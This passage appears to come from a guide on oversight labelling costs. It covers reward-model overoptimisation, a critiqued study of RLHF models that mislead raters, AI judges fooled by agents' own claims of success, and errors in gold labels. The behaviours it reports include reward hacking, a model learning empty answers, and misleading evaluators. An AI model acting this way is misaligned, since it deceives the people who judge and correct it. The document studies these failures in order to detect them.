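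On the fitted curve, the first 5,400 comparisons after the initial 600 bring 41% of the improvement seen over the whole range, while the last 240,000 bring 23%. At 40 cents per comparison, those 5,400 cost $2,160 and the last 240,000 cost $96,000. The curve never becomes completely flat, but a small project would soon be unable to afford a visible improvement.

The early part of the curve may not apply to a typical buyer. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs for every prompt, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 6,000 covered 20. A buyer would normally spread 600 comparisons over hundreds of prompts and might learn more from them. The experiment doesn't show the 2,000-comparison threshold that Gao and colleagues found, perhaps because the newer models had already learned more from text.

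The rule explains why extra optimisation and extra labels have to go together. Under this rule, K should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so doubling K requires squaring that number. If 1,000 relevant comparisons support a given K, doubling it takes a million.

### Finding the peak with human labels

Both studies found the peak by using the gold rater, which a buyer doesn't have. The buyer can instead save several versions of the language model during training and have people compare each one's answers with the starting model's. For each version, 400 comparisons cost $160 at crowd rates and give a win rate with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the reward model's score rises over the last few versions but the human win rate doesn't, the model has probably been optimised past the point where the labels help. The human comparison matters because the win rate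 measured by an AI judge can rise while a model loses basic abilities, as happened with the model that learned to give empty answers.

The simplest remedy is to go back to the version people liked best. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

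Fresh labels on the new model's answers can move the peak. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a gain of d(α − β ln d), where d is the distance the model has moved from its starting point. They calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 4, one round gains 1.2 and four rounds gain 4.0. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which requires a full set of labels every round, so it doesn't show that a buyer should split a fixed number of labels into four smaller sets. Earlier experiments by Asghari and colleagues did, however, also favour frequent updates.

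### When training fools the raters

People can find the peak by comparing answers only if they recognise better ones. The gold rater in these experiments was right by definition, but real raters have weaknesses that a model trained on their choices may learn to exploit.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared raters' verdicts on a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answered questions about long stories and attempted programming problems. Correctness barely changed after training, but raters approved more of the answers.

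| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

A rise in error from 31.3% to 45.7% would increase the number of labels needed to match one error-free label from about 7 to about 135. This estimate uses the earlier formula for noisy labels, which assumes that errors in both directions are equally common. If the errors mostly favoured the model, buying that many labels would be pointless.

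These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They say the bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, so the risk remains plausible, but the table isn't a reliable guide to its size.

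A buyer can test for the problem by checking a small sample of outputs more rigorously than the raters do. If ordinary raters have ten minutes for each program, an engineer might spend an hour on each of 50 programs the model wrote before training and 50 it wrote after. It would be a warning if the raters' approval rate rose and the engineer's pass rate did not rise to match. The remedy is to give raters more time, evidence or expertise, because extra labels collected in the same way would reward the same misleading answers.

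### Judges that repeat one another's mistakes

A buyer may respond to a judge's errors by adding more judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by collecting 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, and having 27 AI models judge them. Each recording contained the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and people had already established whether the agent had completed the task.

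The three most accurate judges were right 89.7%, 89.5% and 89.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Their actual vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. Shared errors limit the benefit of adding more judges, as they do with human raters.

Sun and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges. That is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because accurate judges often agree by both being right. Two judges who were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a kappa of about 0.64 if successes and failures were equally common.

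Judges accepted failed tasks three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors. This is probably because they relied on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots the judges saw hardly affected accuracy. An agent that ended by claiming success could therefore mislead many judges at once.

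On 99% of recordings, at least one judge in the pool was right. A pool of lenient and strict judges would score well on this measure even if the judges had little skill. The most lenient judges accepted 99.8% of successful runs, and the strictest caught 92.2% of failures. With one of each, one or the other would be right on at least 95% of recordings, but the buyer wouldn't know which to believe when they disagreed.

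Changing how a judge was run didn't solve the problem either. More reasoning improved weak judges by a few points but barely helped strong ones. Repeating the same judgement with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of verdicts but didn't make them more accurate on average. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly asking judges to verify that the task is complete, but they haven't tested this.

They did find agreement useful for collecting training data. They kept the roughly 85% of a much larger set of recordings on which strong judges nearly all agreed, and used them to train two small judges. The better one cost a small fraction as much as the best large judge and was right 62.7% of the time on a set of especially hard recordings, compared with 69.7% for the large judge. But filtering by agreement also keeps any mistake that all the judges make.

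Comparing majority votes with gold labels as the panel grows, the check described earlier for shared errors among raters, also works for judges. If adding more of these judges doesn't make the panel more accurate, a person could instead check the computer's final state for a sample of runs that ended with a claim of success. Correcting the panel's average with human labels also works, but the factor-of-two limit applies when the panel is no better than the model it judges.

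### Errors in the reference labels

Gold labels limit the oversight signal when a model makes mistakes about as rarely as the people who wrote the labels. Suppose 5% of the gold labels on a pass/fail test are wrong, and the model's errors are independent of the labeling errors.

| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of recorded failures caused by wrong gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
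| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Wrong labels matter little while the model still makes many mistakes, because most recorded failures are real. Once the model is 99% accurate, five out of six recorded failures come from wrong labels. Training the model to fix those five would teach it wrong answers.

Choosing questions where a model's answer doesn't match the answer key raises the share of questions with errors in the key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets for testing oversight methods, with expert notes on the errors in flawed solutions. For one dataset, the team chose 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which a GPT-4 model had answered differently from the official key. Two clinicians then answered each question, typically taking about 29 minutes. On 97 questions (30%), neither chose the official answer.

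This left 97 official answers too doubtful to use as gold labels, so Recchia and colleagues excluded them from their results. The official answers may still have been right, because the questions were hard and most of the clinicians worked in Britain while the exam reflected American practice. At $180 an hour, two such opinions would cost about $174 per question.

Automatic checks can have the same problem. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that even the best AI judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checking programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks. The disagreement doesn't show whether the judge or the program was wrong. For Sun and colleagues' own test, three people labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers discussed every split decision. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per recording in the final set. At $31 an hour, each recording would cost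 about $24.

A cheaper way to repair an existing test is to recheck only the items on which a strong model's answer differs from the gold label. With 1,000 items, 5% wrong labels and a model that is 95% accurate, about 95 items would need rechecking. At $9 each, an expert could recheck them for $855 instead of $9,000 for the whole test. But corrections to items that one model failed can only raise that model's score. A fairer check includes the items that any of several models failed, plus a random sample of those they all passed, since the models' answers and the gold label may be wrong in the same way.

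### Telling a ceiling from a flat curve

A test can stop distinguishing models while they still differ in ways that matter. In *OSReward*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the full set, at 87.7% and 87.1%. Sun and colleagues also compared them on 284 hard recordings, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed. Sonnet caught 45.5% of the failed runs in that subset, and GPT-5.4 caught 63.1%. A buyer who mainly needs to detect failures would have missed this large difference by looking only at the full-set scores.

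On harder items, however, overall accuracy can be misleading. About 70% of the runs in the hard set were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would be about 70% accurate, as accurate as the best real judge. Averaging a judge's accuracy on successes with its accuracy on failures avoids this problem, because a judge that rejected everything would score only 50%.

A more detailed label can also reveal differences between models that a correct-or-incorrect verdict misses. On a set of graduate-level science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4o was about 5 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was correct. When the models had to name the error in a flawed solution, GPT-4o was 21 to 24 points behind. An AI judge decided whether each description matched the expert's, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that models sometimes reached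 the correct verdict without understanding the mistake.

More detail doesn't help if raters can't use it consistently. In one programming task, models had to find the flaw in an argument that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The best model's description matched the reference 24% of the time, but a second expert's matched it only 26%. Better models can't score much higher here until experts agree on what counts as the error. *OSReward* had a similar problem with its ratings of how well an agent's actions matched the user's intent, because AI judges gave nearly every successful run the top mark.

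Sometimes the curve is flat because of the raters. On the medical questions with reliable answers, a single clinician correctly judged 58% of the model-written solutions, compared with 84% for o3-mini. Another clinician working alone would probably add little, but Recchia and colleagues note that several working together might do better. The curve can also flatten as raters gain skill. Evidence that helped fact-checkers as beginners no longer helped them once they were practised.

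Only the Lojban (a constructed language) dataset in *FindTheFlaws* still clearly separated human experts from the best models of early 2025, and newer models may have closed that gap. On the standard programming task, experts were right 98.4% of the time and o3-mini 97.2%, so that set is saturated as a test of the strongest models. Researchers can still use it to test whether an oversight method helps a weak judge supervise a stronger model.

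More labels also stop being useful when no plausible result would change the buyer's decision. If 60% of people would pass a joke, adding raters will make the estimate more precise, but the raters will still disagree. If a developer requires a 90% pass rate and 480 of 500 random outputs pass, the rate is 96% with a margin of error under 2 points. Another 500 labels of the same kind would almost certainly not change the decision, though 50 labels on a rare type of request might.
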